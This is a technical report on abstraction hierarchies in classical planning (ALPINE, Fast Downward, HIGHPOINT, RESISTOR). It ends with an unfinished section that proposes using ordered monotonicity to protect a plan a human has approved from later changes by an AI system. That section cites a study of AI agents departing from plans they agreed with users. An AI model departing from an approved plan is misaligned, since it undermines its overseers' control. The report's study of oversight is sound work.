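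Knoblock concedes that this was "not a completely fair comparison", because ABSTRIPS produced its levels for the STRIPS planner, which used best-first search and could switch to another plan when the current one started to look worse. The test shows that badly chosen levels can be worse than none for a depth-first planner, but it doesn't show how ABSTRIPS's levels would have performed with STRIPS.

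The test does not isolate the effect of ordered monotonicity either. The two systems also differ in whether they use reduced or relaxed models, and only ALPINE fits its hierarchy to each problem. Either difference could have contributed to the result.

### What the gains depend on

The reported times include building a hierarchy for each problem, which took an average of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the domain. They exclude ALPINE's one-time analysis of each domain, which took 33.9 seconds for the extended robot domain, 14.9 for the machine shop and 12.3 for the STRIPS domain.

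Spread over 250 robot problems, the initial analysis adds only about 0.14 seconds per problem, but it can matter more to someone solving just one. With the analysis time included, the three-box problem takes 53.1 seconds, still far below the 194.6 seconds without levels. But the STRIPS example takes 22.5 seconds, compared with 14.5 for plain PRODIGY. None of these figures includes the time a designer spends writing the axioms and marking the primary effects.

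Bacchus and Yang suggest that the downward refinement property, which means that every abstract plan for a solvable problem has a refinement, also contributed significantly to the gains. They found that the hierarchies Knoblock tested in the Tower of Hanoi, the extended robot domain and the machine shop had this property. If they are right, the experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from ordered monotonicity.

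Their finding is hard to reconcile with Knoblock's account of the three-box problem. He notes that the planner may fail to refine an abstract plan because it cannot unlock a door, and may have to return to the abstract level for a different plan. He also says that abstraction levels could reduce total search even on problems that required this backtracking. If so, the downward refinement property cannot explain all the gains.

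All of ALPINE's timings come from one depth-first planner of the early 1990s, so they do not show how much time a planner with a different search method would save. The results also depend on the choice of domains, because ALPINE could find useful levels in all of those tested. Knoblock reports that ALPINE could not generate any abstractions in the blocks world, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order. Running ALPINE there only adds to the planning time.

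## Why do the levels often collapse into one?

ALPINE finds no abstraction when its whole constraint graph is one strongly connected component. All the literals must then share a single level, which is the full problem. Fink and Yang call this the "collapsing problem" and argue that it prevents ALPINE from handling many practical problems.

### Three blocks on a table

In the blocks world, a planner may move a block if nothing is on top of it, and may put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on the table.

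Each move replaces one statement about a block's position with another, so all the statements about one block's position share a level. Moving B requires that neither A nor C be on top of it, which gives

- Level(position of B) ≥ Level(position of A)
- Level(position of B) ≥ Level(position of C)

Moving A or C gives constraints of the same kind. Together, the constraints form a cycle, so the positions of all three blocks must be at the same level. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this cycle because a larger disk can never be on top of a smaller one, whereas any block in the blocks world can be on top of any other.

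Knoblock points out that useful levels still exist for this goal, with the position of C at the top, B below it and A at the bottom. Suppose C starts on top of A, and B is on the table. The plan at level 2 has one step, which moves C to the table. Level 1 adds a step that moves B onto C, and level 0 adds one that moves A onto B. Neither added step moves a block whose position was set at a higher level.

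ALPINE misses this hierarchy because its constraints cover situations that the operators allow but that never occur in this problem. The constraint from A to B covers the case in which B is on top of A and has to move before A can, but here B is never on top of A.

Knoblock does not say where the blocks start, but whether the levels are ordered monotonic depends on it. Suppose B starts on top of A, and A on top of C. The shortest plan at level 1 moves B from A to C. At level 0, the planner has to move A off C first, which it can't do while B is on A. To keep the abstract step, it has to move B to the table, move A to the table, put B back on A and then move B onto C. Two of the inserted steps move B, whose position is on the higher level, so the same levels are not ordered monotonic for this starting position.

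ALPINE ignores the initial state, so its levels have to be safe for every starting position, and it is right to reject Knoblock's hierarchy. A program would also have to examine the initial state to accept the hierarchy in the cases where it works.

### The same puzzle described in different ways

Collapse can also come from how a designer describes the actions. Knoblock compares three descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi:

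| Description of the moves | Operators | Levels for three disks |
|---|---|---|
| One operator for each disk and each pair of pegs | 18 | 3 |
| One operator for each disk | 3 | 3 |
| One operator for any disk | 1 | 1 |

With one operator per disk, the pegs are variables, so ALPINE no longer distinguishes "the large disk is on peg 1" from "the large disk is on peg 3". This doesn't change the hierarchy because those literals share a level anyway. With a single operator, the disk is a variable too. The operator requires that no smaller disk be on either of the two pegs involved, but separate static facts specify which disks are smaller, and the planner checks them only when it uses the operator. ALPINE therefore has only one type of literal, "disk on peg", and one level.

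Knoblock built an extended version of ALPINE that solves this by *partial evaluation*. Before it looks for constraints, the program fills in the operator's variables as far as the static facts allow. The medium and small disks are smaller than the large disk, so the precondition for moving the large disk becomes that neither of them is on the two pegs. No disk is smaller than the small disk, so its precondition disappears. The basic algorithm then finds the usual three levels.

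The same technique can separate individual objects in other domains. In the machine shop, it can put the shape of one part on a different level from the shape of another, because the parts do not interact until the planner schedules them. In the robot domain, it can treat a door as important if it appears in the goal and treat the other doors as details.

Giving each object its own literals makes the graph larger, and the time to build the hierarchy grows with the number of literals. Knoblock suggests expanding only some types of object, such as the parts in the machine shop. Partial evaluation also needs static facts that distinguish the objects. The blocks world has no rule about which block may be on top of which, and the cycle above appears even though each block has its own literals.

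Adding operators can destroy levels. Fink extends the Tower of Hanoi with moves that carry two disks at once. Moving the small and medium disks together changes both positions, so they have to share a level. Moving the medium and large disks together adds the large disk to that level, which leaves only one level even though all the old plans still work.

Fink solves this by counting only the larger disk's position as the primary effect of a two-disk move. A planner that follows this rule never moves two disks just to get the smaller one somewhere, so the hierarchy has three levels again. His program selects the primary effects automatically and tries to keep as many levels as possible. Every operator must have at least one primary effect, and every achievable literal must be a primary effect of some operator, since the planner could not achieve it otherwise.

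### Two keys and a safe

Fink and Yang found a source of unnecessary constraints that does not depend on the planner. In their example, a robot needs two keys to unlock a safe. Once the safe is open, the robot can put the keys inside. It can start out holding both keys, but whenever it picks one up, it loses the other.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up key 1 | keys not in safe | has key 1; does not have key 2 |
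| Pick up key 2 | keys not in safe | has key 2; does not have key 1 |
| Unlock safe | has key 1; has key 2 | safe unlocked |
| Open safe | safe unlocked | safe open |
| Put keys in safe | safe open; has key 1; has key 2 | keys in safe |

Picking up a key changes whether the robot has each key, so "has key 1" and "has key 2" share a level. The preconditions then complete a cycle:

Level(has keys) ≥ Level(keys in safe) ≥ Level(safe open) ≥ Level(safe unlocked) ≥ Level(has keys)

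All five literals end up on one level. Fink and Yang note that this happens even with the constraints for a single problem.

But the last constraint in the cycle is for a case that can't occur, in which a planner inserts a step to unlock the safe and then has to fetch the keys. If the robot is missing a key, it can never get both, so no correct plan can unlock the safe. If it has both keys, it doesn't need to fetch them.

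Fink and Yang call a precondition p of an operator α *forbidding* if α appears in no correct plan that starts from a state where p is false. For example, a precondition that no operator can achieve is forbidding. "Has key 1" and "has key 2" are forbidding preconditions of both unlocking the safe and putting the keys inside.

Fink and Yang therefore replace the rule about preconditions with a weaker one, Restriction 2′:

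Level(e) ≥ Level(p) for every effect e and every precondition p of an operator, unless p is a forbidding precondition of that operator.

The rule that all effects of an operator share a level stays as it was. In the example, two kinds of constraint disappear: "safe unlocked" and "keys in safe" no longer have to be at least as high as "has keys". The rest form a chain with four levels:

- Level 3: has key 1, has key 2
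- Level 2: keys in safe
- Level 1: safe open
- Level 0: safe unlocked

Suppose the robot has both keys, the safe is locked, and the goal is for the keys to be in the safe. The plan at level 3 is empty, because who has the keys is not part of the goal. Level 2 adds putting the keys in the safe, level 1 adds opening the safe, and level 0 adds unlocking it. Neither opening nor unlocking the safe moves the keys, so neither step disturbs a higher level.

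The number of levels again depends on the description. In his thesis, Fink describes the same robot with one variable for each key, which can be "in hand", "on floor" or "in safe". Putting the keys in the safe then changes the same variables as picking them up, so there are only three levels.

### Finding forbidding preconditions

The definition covers every plan from every state in which a precondition is false, so a program can't apply it by checking cases one at a time. Fink and Yang give an algorithm that finds some forbidding preconditions of an operator α by colouring:

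1. Paint all the preconditions of α black.
2. For each black precondition, look for an operator that achieves it without negating any other black precondition of α. If there is one, paint the precondition white.
3. If step 2 painted anything white, repeat it. Otherwise, stop.

An operator negates a literal if the literal is always false after the operator runs. This happens when the operator makes the literal false, or requires it to be false and doesn't change it.

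The algorithm starts with three black preconditions for putting the keys in the safe. Opening the safe achieves "safe open" without affecting the keys, so "safe open" turns white. The only way to get either key is to pick it up, which loses the other, so both key preconditions stay black and the next round changes nothing.

The preconditions that are still black at the end are certainly forbidding. If one of them is false, any operator that makes it true makes another black one false, so they can never all hold at once and α can never run. The algorithm is also fast. Each round except the last turns at least one precondition white, so there is at most one more round than there are preconditions.

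White preconditions may be forbidding too, because the colouring checks only one operator at a time. An operator may achieve a precondition without directly harming the others, but have requirements of its own that make it impossible to use. To show that a white precondition is *not* forbidding, a program can search for a state in which the precondition is false and a plan that leads from there to a state in which α can run. For "safe open", a one-step plan is enough. If the robot has both keys and the safe is unlocked but closed, it can open the safe.

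This search takes polynomial time if the length of the plans is limited, but it can then miss longer plans. Without a limit, it is a planning problem in itself. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, notes that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Fink offers no test that is both exact and fast, and some preconditions can remain undecided after both of his tests.

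A planner can treat the undecided preconditions as not forbidding and keep their constraints. This is safe, but the planner may lose levels it could have used.

### What the exact condition proves

Fink and Yang state that a hierarchy is ordered monotonic *if and only if* it satisfies the shared-effects rule and Restriction 2′. This is stronger than Knoblock's theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. They refer to Fink's thesis for the proof, but the result there is slightly different.

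The thesis shows that such a hierarchy is *semi-ordered*, so the planner can safely remove any inserted steps that change higher-level literals. Suppose a planner refines an abstract plan at level i, and then removes every inserted step that changes anything above level i. Since the effects of an operator share a level, the removed steps changed nothing on level i or below. The proof checks that the remaining steps can still run:

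- *An inserted step with an ordinary precondition.* The step's effects are on level i or below, so by Restriction 2′ the precondition is too. The removed steps did not affect it.
- *An inserted step with a forbidding precondition.* The precondition must have been true in every earlier state, or the step could never have run. No earlier step made it false, so removing some of them makes no difference.
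- *A step from the abstract plan.* The removed steps did not affect its preconditions on level i. Its higher-level preconditions now depend only on other steps from the abstract plan, which was already correct.

The same reasoning applies to the goals, so the shorter plan works.

For the other direction, Fink shows that breaking either rule leads to a bad refinement. Suppose an operator has one effect on a low level and another on a higher one. In the initial state, the operator can run and neither effect holds yet, and the goal is the low-level effect. The abstract plan is empty because its goal is empty. The refinement is that operator alone, which changes the higher-level literal, and the planner can't remove it without losing the goal.

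If Restriction 2′ fails, some operator has a non-forbidding precondition on a higher level than its effects. A plan can then reach the operator from some state in which the precondition is false. If the goal is one of the operator's effects, the abstract plan is again empty, and the refinement must include a step that changes the precondition.

Both constructions require a free choice of initial state, so Fink claims this direction only for domains without rules that exclude some states. The blocks world has such rules. For example, two blocks can't be directly on top of the same block.

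The result also shows that forbidding preconditions help little in many domains. If a planner can get from any state to any other, the only forbidding preconditions are static ones. In the world with three rooms and two doors, the robot can reopen any door it has closed and return to any room it has left, so Restriction 2′ removes nothing and the levels still collapse. The safe is different because losing a key is irreversible.

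### Stricter plans and learned constraints

Some cycles disappear if the planner has to remove useless steps more thoroughly. In Fink's example, a person can build a good credit history by paying bills or by making regular payments on a loan. Making loan payments requires a loan, and getting a loan requires a good credit history, so having a loan and having good credit must share a level.

Taking out a loan requires good credit, so nobody without a loan would take one out to build good credit. Under Knoblock's weak test of justification, a plan that includes taking out a loan for this purpose can still count as justified. Fink's stricter test rejects any plan that would still work with a single step removed, so it rejects this one. "Having a loan" can then go on the higher level. Someone who starts with a loan can still make payments on it without having to get one first.

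To apply this idea in general, a program would have to know every plan that passes the stricter test. Fink avoids this by learning the constraints during planning. The program starts with only the shared-effects rule. If it finds a justified plan in which an operator's precondition was false at some earlier point, it adds the missing constraint, rebuilds the hierarchy and starts planning again from the top. Each precondition of each operator can cause a restart at most once, so the total number of restarts over the hierarchy's lifetime has a fixed limit.

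Knoblock left a similar proposal for future work. His program would start with no constraints and stop whenever a step changed a higher-level condition. It would then use explanation-based learning to explain the change and turn the explanation into a rule that puts one literal above another in similar circumstances.

Knoblock's rules are promising for the blocks world because they could apply to only some goals and starting positions. But a constraint that Fink's program adds applies to every later problem, so a series of towers in different orders would eventually produce the full cycle.

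Both methods give up the guarantee that ALPINE offers in advance. The program learns a constraint only after a plan has violated it, and Knoblock says the learned constraints would be necessary but not sufficient for ordered monotonicity. Fink accepts that some may still be missing after long use, but he thinks this does little harm because the planner's usual tasks have not required them. His view is reasonable when the purpose is to save time, since the worst outcome is a restart.

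### The graph under another name

Planning researchers have since used ALPINE's graph widely, mostly for other purposes. *Planning over Chain Causal Graphs for Variables with Domains of Size 5* (2014) credits Knoblock with introducing what researchers now call the *causal graph*. Helmert agrees, but adds that Knoblock didn't name it and that the term first appeared in a 1997 paper by Williams and Nayak.

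In Helmert's definition of a causal graph, each variable is a node. There is an arc from v to w if some operator needs a particular value of v in order to change w, or if some operator changes both. ALPINE records the same dependencies, but its edges for preconditions point the other way, from the effect to the precondition.

In Helmert's restatement of Knoblock's theorem, an abstraction is ordered monotonic if no path leads from a variable it keeps to one it drops. The levels collapse into one when such a path exists no matter which variables the abstraction drops. Helmert reports that this collapse is "not uncommon" and that useful ordered monotonic hierarchies are rare.

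The choice of variables matters as much for Helmert as it did for Knoblock. A single variable can have many values, such as all the places where a truck might be. If each statement has its own node instead, the graph has cycles in all the common test domains except a trivial one. With one variable per object, the graph of a typical delivery problem has no cycles. Its arcs run only from vehicles to parcels, because a vehicle has to be in the right place to load a parcel but can drive anywhere regardless of where the parcels are.

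ALPINE's basic algorithm would find the same structure without the new variables. All the statements about one truck's location would form a strongly connected component, and the parcels would go on a higher level than the vehicles. For this kind of cycle, grouping statements into variables has the same effect as grouping literals into components.

### Cutting the cycles

Fast Downward, the planner that Helmert describes, handles collapse by ignoring part of the problem. It searches forward from the initial state and estimates at each state how much work remains. It makes this estimate by working down the causal graph from the goals, much like a planner that refines an abstract plan. This requires a graph without cycles, so the program removes arcs until no cycles remain.

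The program begins, like ALPINE, by finding the strongly connected components. Within each component, it weights each arc by the number of operators or axioms responsible for it. It then puts the variable whose incoming arcs have the lowest total weight at the bottom and repeats this with the remaining variables. Finally, it keeps only the arcs that lead from lower variables to higher ones. Each removed arc stands for preconditions that the estimate will ignore, so the aim is to ignore as few as possible. Finding the best set of arcs to remove is a hard problem, so the program uses this quick approximation.

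In one test domain, a robot moves around a grid with one locked location and has to carry a key there to unlock it. The robot's position depends on the lock, and the lock depends on the key and the robot. To break this cycle, Fast Downward ignores the requirement that the robot unlock the location before entering it. ABSTRIPS made the same kind of mistake when it planned a walk through a closed door.

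The mistake does less damage in Fast Downward, which uses its simplified problem only to choose which states to examine next. The search itself respects every precondition. A poor simplification makes the estimates worse and the search longer, but it doesn't leave the planner with a faulty abstract plan to repair. ABSTRIPS had to make such repairs because it committed to an abstract plan first. Helmert writes that ordered monotonicity turns from a "must-have" into a "nice-to-have".

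Fast Downward won the main track for planners of its kind at the international planning competition in 2004. Its win shows that the dependencies ALPINE looked for are useful even when they form cycles. The win is not evidence for ordered monotonicity, because Fast Downward does not use that property and never produces an intermediate plan that a later stage has to preserve.

The blocks world is still difficult, and Helmert calls it nearly the worst case. The variables that record what is on top of each block all depend on each other, and the state of the robot's hand is linked to everything. Breaking these circular dependencies in any way loses a lot of information. An earlier version of the planner did worst in a domain that contains a blocks-world problem.

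### Does a graph without cycles make planning easy?

Problems without cycles avoid this collapse but are not necessarily easy to solve. Helmert gives sufficient conditions for a solution to exist: the causal graph has no cycles, each variable can get from any of its values to any other, no operator or goal has contradictory requirements, and no variable's value follows automatically from the others. Under these conditions, a simple procedure finds a plan without backtracking. It first plans the changes to a variable that no other variable depends on, then inserts the steps those changes require.

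The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions if each disk's position is one variable. But the shortest plan for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. So even a planner that never has to reconsider a choice can need exponential time to write down the plan.

The problem gets even harder without the condition that variables can move freely between their values. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2011) studied operators that change only one variable at a time. Under Helmert's definition, a graph without cycles requires such operators. In general, planning with them is as hard as planning with any others, and Helmert reports Brafman and Domshlak's finding that this remains true even if the graph has no cycles.

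Brafman and Domshlak found an efficient algorithm for a narrower class. The graph must have no loops, even ignoring the direction of its arcs, and each variable must have just two values and depend directly on only a limited number of others. They also found that the difficulty of planning is closely related to the number of different paths through the graph.

The number of values each variable can take also matters. *Planning over Chain Causal Graphs for Variables with Domains of Size 5* examines the simplest graph that connects all the variables, a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before it. Planning over such a chain is easy when each variable has two values but NP-hard when each has five.

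*A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (2014) shows that the shape of the causal graph alone guarantees polynomial-time planning if there is a fixed limit on the number of variables in each connected part. Without such a limit, there is no guarantee, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. "Connected" here ignores the direction of the arcs, so the problem has to split into small, independent pieces. A hierarchy is a weaker structure, because its lower levels serve the higher ones and so remain connected to them.

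Similar analysis appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Bernhard Hengst's HEXQ orders the variables by how often they change and puts the ones that change most often at the lowest level. VISA, by Anders Jonsson and Andrew Barto, is closer to ALPINE. It draws a causal graph from a model of the actions' effects, merges the variables in each strongly connected component, and learns separate skills for changing the variables that others depend on. VISA merges cycles where Fast Downward cuts them, so its hierarchy can also collapse if all the variables depend on each other and form a single component.

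## Why can a protected abstract plan still be impossible to complete?

Even when the levels do not collapse, they can leave a planner with an abstract plan it cannot complete. Suppose a north door and a south door connect rooms 1 and 2. The robot and a box are in room 1, and the goal is to get the box into room 2. The south door is unlocked, but the north door is locked and its key is in a locked storeroom, with the storeroom's key also inside.

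For a goal like this, ALPINE puts the rooms the boxes are in on the top level, and the robot, the keys and the locks on lower levels. At the top level the planner ignores locks, so it has no reason to prefer one door to the other. If it chooses to push the box through the north door, it finds at the next level that the door has to be unlocked. The robot has to enter the storeroom to get the key, but to enter it needs a key it cannot reach. The planner has to return to the top level and choose the south door.

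The hierarchy is still ordered monotonic. PRODIGY may insert steps that move the robot, pick up keys or open doors, none of which changes which room a box is in. But ordered monotonicity only limits what the inserted steps may change, and for the north door no sequence of inserted steps completes the plan.

The problem has a solution, so the work on the north door was wasted. If that door were the only way into room 2, the failure would correctly show that the problem has no solution. The downward refinement property prevents such wasted work by requiring every abstract plan for a solvable problem to have a refinement. Bacchus and Yang point out that in an ordered monotonic hierarchy, the chance of refining an abstract plan may be very low.

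### Interference is not difficulty

ALPINE's constraints record whether achieving one literal could change another, but not how hard a literal is to achieve or whether it can be achieved at all. Whether the robot can reach the key depends on where the key starts and which doors are initially locked, but ALPINE does not use the initial state to build its levels.

It might seem better to put the locks above the boxes, so that the planner would deal with them first. But pushing a box through a door requires the door to be unlocked, which gives

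Level(box in room) ≥ Level(door unlocked).

The locks therefore cannot go above the boxes. The only other safe choice is to put both on the same level, which loses some of the abstraction.

David Smith and Mark Peot criticised ALPINE's hierarchies in 1992 for this kind of backtracking. At an abstract level, the planner may have to choose particular objects for an operator's variables, such as which door to use, and a poor choice can make the plan impossible to refine.

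In *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues use Smith and Peot's manufacturing domain as an example. The task is to take an object from stock, shape it, drill it and paint it. Only steel objects can take paint, and only one object in stock is steel. ALPINE puts "shaped" at the highest of three levels, "drilled" below it and "painted" at the bottom. The planner therefore picks an object to shape and adds the drilling before it considers the paint. If the object isn't steel, the planner finds out only at the lowest level that it cannot paint it.

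If there are 100 objects in stock and the planner tries them in random order, it will try an average of 49.5 unsuitable ones before it reaches the steel one. ALPINE puts "the object is steel" at the top level because no operator can change it, but this doesn't help. Only the painting step requires steel, and that step isn't part of the plan until the lowest level.

Even with this backtracking, abstraction can reduce the total search, since several failed attempts at small subproblems can take less time than one search of the full problem. Whether it does depends on how many abstract plans fail and how much work the planner does on each before backtracking.

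### When failed plans cost the most

*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) models each abstract plan as having a fixed probability p of being refinable to the next level. In this model, abstraction greatly speeds up search when p is very high or very low, but not necessarily when it is in between.

If p is high, the planner rarely has to backtrack. If p is very low, it has to try many abstract plans, but most fail immediately. In the middle range, the planner may refine a bad plan through several levels before ruling out every way of completing it.

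Suppose each plan has B possible refinements. To show that a plan is a dead end, the planner tries to refine it, and if this succeeds, which has probability p in the model, it has to rule out all B results as well. Over several levels, the expected number of plans to examine is

1 + pB + (pB)² + (pB)³ + …

If B is 10 and p is 0.05, this sum stays below 2 however many levels there are. If p is 0.5, the first four terms add up to 156. The sum starts to grow without limit at p = 1/B, which is close to zero when plans have many possible refinements. According to Bacchus and Yang, plans usually do have many, so in practice even hierarchies with a low p tend to be above this threshold and require a lot of search.

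The formula overestimates the work involved if failures are independent, as the model assumes. When p is 0.5, the chance that all ten refinements of a plan fail at the next step is only 1 in 1,024. The planner would therefore detect nearly every dead end immediately, because the plan could not be refined even once.

But planning failures often share a cause. If an abstract plan uses a door that cannot be opened, every refinement of it will fail at the level where doors are considered, no matter how the levels above are filled in. The planner may try many of these refinements before it gives up on the plan. The warning drawn from the model is therefore reasonable in such cases, even though they don't fit its assumption of independence.

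Bacchus and Yang also considered hierarchies in which p differs between levels. These usually work better if p increases towards the bottom, because the planner then discovers most failures before it has done much work on a plan. In the manufacturing hierarchy, p decreases towards the bottom, because any object can be shaped and drilled and the only step likely to fail comes last.

### How HIGHPOINT estimates refinability

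ABSTRIPS and Jens Christensen's system PABLO had both taken into account the difficulty of achieving conditions, but they considered each condition separately. A robot with one free hand may be able to pick up either of two keys in one step but be unable to hold both at once.

Bacchus and Yang's HIGHPOINT combines ALPINE's analysis of interference with a measure of difficulty. It works in four steps:

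1. Run ALPINE to find which literals must share a level and which orders of these groups are safe.
2. For each pair of groups, and each order that the constraints allow, estimate the probability that a plan for the upper group can be refined to include the lower one.
3. Merge two groups if the estimate is below a threshold, chosen by the user, in every order that the constraints allow. Any groups that have to lie between them become part of the merged group.
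4. Put the remaining groups in order. Where the constraints leave a choice, arrange them so that the estimates increase from top to bottom.

To make an estimate, HIGHPOINT randomly picks pairs of operators with particular objects filled in. The second operator must be able to follow the first in an abstract plan and must have a precondition in the lower group. HIGHPOINT works out what is certain to be true after the first operator, then runs the planner AbTweak from there, with a time limit, to try to achieve the second operator's preconditions. The estimate is the proportion of these small problems that AbTweak solves. If HIGHPOINT finds no suitable pairs, it sets the estimate to 1.

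The test comes from Bacchus and Yang's theorem that a hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, for every such pair, a short sequence of steps can connect the two operators without changing anything on a higher level. Checking every pair could take a long time in a large domain, so HIGHPOINT checks only a sample, which gives a high probability of refinement instead of a guarantee.

In one test domain, a robot moves boxes between rooms by pulling or carrying them. It has to attach a box before pulling it and load a box before carrying it, and the doors have to be open. ALPINE's constraints put "box in room" at the top and allow "attached", "loaded" and "door open" in any order below. The hierarchy ALPINE produced had "door open" at the bottom.

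Attaching or loading a box is always possible, but some doors cannot be opened. Each sampled problem for "door open" requires opening one particular door, so the estimate is close to the proportion of doors that can be opened. If the estimate is above the threshold, HIGHPOINT moves "door open" to just below "box in room", and the planner checks the route before it considers how to move the box. If it is below, HIGHPOINT merges the two levels.

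HIGHPOINT only merges levels or chooses between orders that ALPINE's constraints allow, so its hierarchies are still ordered monotonic. But its estimates can be too optimistic for long plans, because each one covers a single pair of neighbouring steps. If 80 per cent of the doors can be opened, a randomly chosen route through five doors has about a 33 per cent chance of being passable.

### Difficulty as electrical resistance

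In *Calculating Criticalities*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues (1996) proposed a faster way to estimate difficulty, without solving any planning problems. Their program, RESISTOR, treats preconditions like electrical resistors. An operator with several preconditions is harder to apply, as resistance adds up in series, and a literal that several operators can achieve is easier to achieve, as parallel paths lower the total resistance.

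Let C(p, n) be the difficulty of a literal p when the program looks up to n operators deep, and C(α, n) the difficulty of applying an operator α. If the starting difficulty of every literal is 1, then

- C(p, 0) = 1
- C(α, n) = the sum of C(q, n − 1) over all preconditions q of α
- 1/C(p, n) = 1 + the sum of 1/C(α, n) over all operators α that achieve p

The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, then puts the literals with the highest values at the top. A literal that no operator can change keeps the value 1, so it always goes on the highest level.

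In the manufacturing domain, shaping has one precondition, an object to work on, so its difficulty is 1 and the value of "shaped" is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. "Drilled" has the same value. Painting also requires the object to be steel, so its difficulty is 2 and the value of "painted" is 1/(1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.67. RESISTOR therefore puts "painted" above the other two, and the planner has to choose a steel object before it plans the shaping and drilling.

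RESISTOR gets this right without using any information about the stock. It would choose the same levels if every object were steel, while HIGHPOINT's estimates depend on the objects in the domain. RESISTOR's values also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Listing an extra precondition makes an operator seem harder to apply, even if that precondition is always true.

### How much HIGHPOINT helped

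When every door in the robot domain could be opened, Bacchus and Yang found that HIGHPOINT and ALPINE produced the same hierarchy, so HIGHPOINT's extra analysis brought no benefit. When some doors could not be opened, AbTweak solved a set of problems of equal length almost twice as fast with HIGHPOINT's levels as with ALPINE's.

The advantage was smaller when Bundy and colleagues tested the same domain. They ran AbTweak on 120 problems in which two doors were permanently locked, leaving only one route between any two rooms. The average planning times, in seconds, were:

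| Steps in the plan | Problems solved | ALPINE | HIGHPOINT | RESISTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 40 | 6.20 | 5.33 | 5.32 |
| 8 | 24 | 39.42 | 29.03 | 28.99 |
| 10 | 7 with ALPINE, 8 with the others | 82.58 | 69.64 | 67.45 |

AbTweak reached the limit of 2,000 nodes on eight problems with the levels from HIGHPOINT and RESISTOR, and on nine with ALPINE's.

For the eight-step problems, HIGHPOINT's levels cut the average time by about a quarter compared with ALPINE's, but the average number of nodes fell only from 775 to 753. Bundy and colleagues think node counts are often the more reliable measure. ALPINE's worse averages, they report, came entirely from a few problems on which AbTweak backtracked extensively, so the choice of levels made little difference on most problems.

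HIGHPOINT's sampling also takes time. In the version of the domain where every door could be opened, HIGHPOINT took 22.32 seconds to build its hierarchy, compared with 0.18 for RESISTOR and 0.01 for ALPINE. If it takes about as long when doors are locked, the time saved on eight-step problems would make up for this after three problems.

Both teams tested the levels with AbTweak, but Knoblock had designed ALPINE for PRODIGY. HIGHPOINT also used AbTweak to make its estimates, which may have given it an advantage.

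The levels made more difference in another of Bacchus and Yang's domains, where the task is to print a file. The planner has to load the file onto a computer, and both the computer and the printer have to be plugged in and turned on. In Bundy and colleagues' version of the test, only one computer and one printer were close enough to a power outlet. Below the facts that no operator can change, the three programs chose these levels, from highest to lowest:

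| ALPINE | HIGHPOINT | RESISTOR |
|---|---|---|
| file printed | file printed | file printed |
| file loaded | file loaded | device plugged in |
| power on | power on, device plugged in | power on |
| device plugged in | | file loaded |

With ALPINE's levels, AbTweak chooses a computer and a printer, loads the file and turns the devices on before finding, at the lowest level, that the cable does not reach an outlet. Bundy and colleagues report that this caused a lot of backtracking. HIGHPOINT's levels required much less, and RESISTOR's did slightly better, especially on the larger problems.

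RESISTOR's hierarchy is not ordered monotonic. A device must be plugged in before it can be turned on, but the abstract plan doesn't require this until the planner reaches the "power on" level. At that level, the planner may have to insert a step that plugs the device in, which changes a literal on a higher level. The change is harmless because no abstract step relies on the device being unplugged. The planner also detects an unreachable outlet before it plans how to load the file. In this domain, RESISTOR's hierarchy helped slightly more than an ordered monotonic one.

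In Bacchus and Yang's third domain, planes carry cargo between airports, and the cargo has to change terminals at each stopover, which is possible only at some airports. ALPINE put the cargo's airport at a higher level than its terminal, so most of the routes the planner chose failed at the lower level. HIGHPOINT merged the two, leaving one level apart from the unchangeable facts, and the planner became much faster on the longer problems. Bacchus and Yang concluded that in this domain "we are better off not using a hierarchy at all".

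### Plans that can be completed but are far too long

Even a hierarchy with the downward refinement property can lead to exponentially longer plans than another hierarchy for the same problem. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Backstrom and Jonsson (1995) constructed a family of problems with two hierarchies that both have this property and satisfy ALPINE's constraints. For a problem with n atomic statements, where n is even, one hierarchy leads to a plan of n steps, while the shortest plan possible with the other has 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps. With 20 statements, the plans have 20 and 2,046 steps. ALPINE may choose either hierarchy, and HIGHPOINT cannot distinguish them because every abstract plan can be refined in both.

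## Could the property protect what a human has approved in an AI system's plan?

Knoblock wanted to keep an abstract plan intact to save search. The same guarantee might be useful when a person has to approve an AI system's plan before the system acts. Reading a long plan takes time, so the reviewer could approve it at a higher level and let the system fill in the rest. The literals at that level are the *approved conditions*. If the levels are ordered monotonic, no step the system inserts later can change an approved condition.

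Knoblock does not discuss human review in his account of ALPINE. The proposal is this report's own extrapolation from his theorem, and the migration example used to test it below is invented.

Some AI agents already ask for approval of a plan. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent framework for control systems, such as those of a particle accelerator. The framework writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) shows its plan to the user, who can approve it or ask for changes. After approval, the agent has access to all its tools and can request a revised plan if it gets an unexpected result. Approving the plan does not by itself limit which steps the agent may add.

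Users complain about agents that depart from a plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about failed delegation, classed 763 of them (11.5 per cent) as departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user and agent had agreed on. This is a share of reported failures, so it does not show how often agents depart from their plans.

### A migration with three goals

Suppose an AI system has to move a company's data to a new database. At the end, the data must be in the new database, the service that uses it must be running, and an old archive must still exist. The system has five operators:

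| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pause service | service running | service not running |
| Migrate data | service not running; backup exists | data migrated |
| Resume service | service not running; data migrated | service running |
| Back up | credentials issued | backup exists |
| Issue credentials | none | credentials issued |

At the start, the service is running and the archive exists. There is no backup, nobody has issued credentials, and the data is still in the old database.

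Restriction 1 gives these constraints between different literals:

- Level(data migrated) ≥ Level(service running)
- Level(data migrated) ≥ Level(backup exists)
- Level(service running) ≥ Level(data migrated)
- Level(backup exists) ≥ Level(credentials issued)

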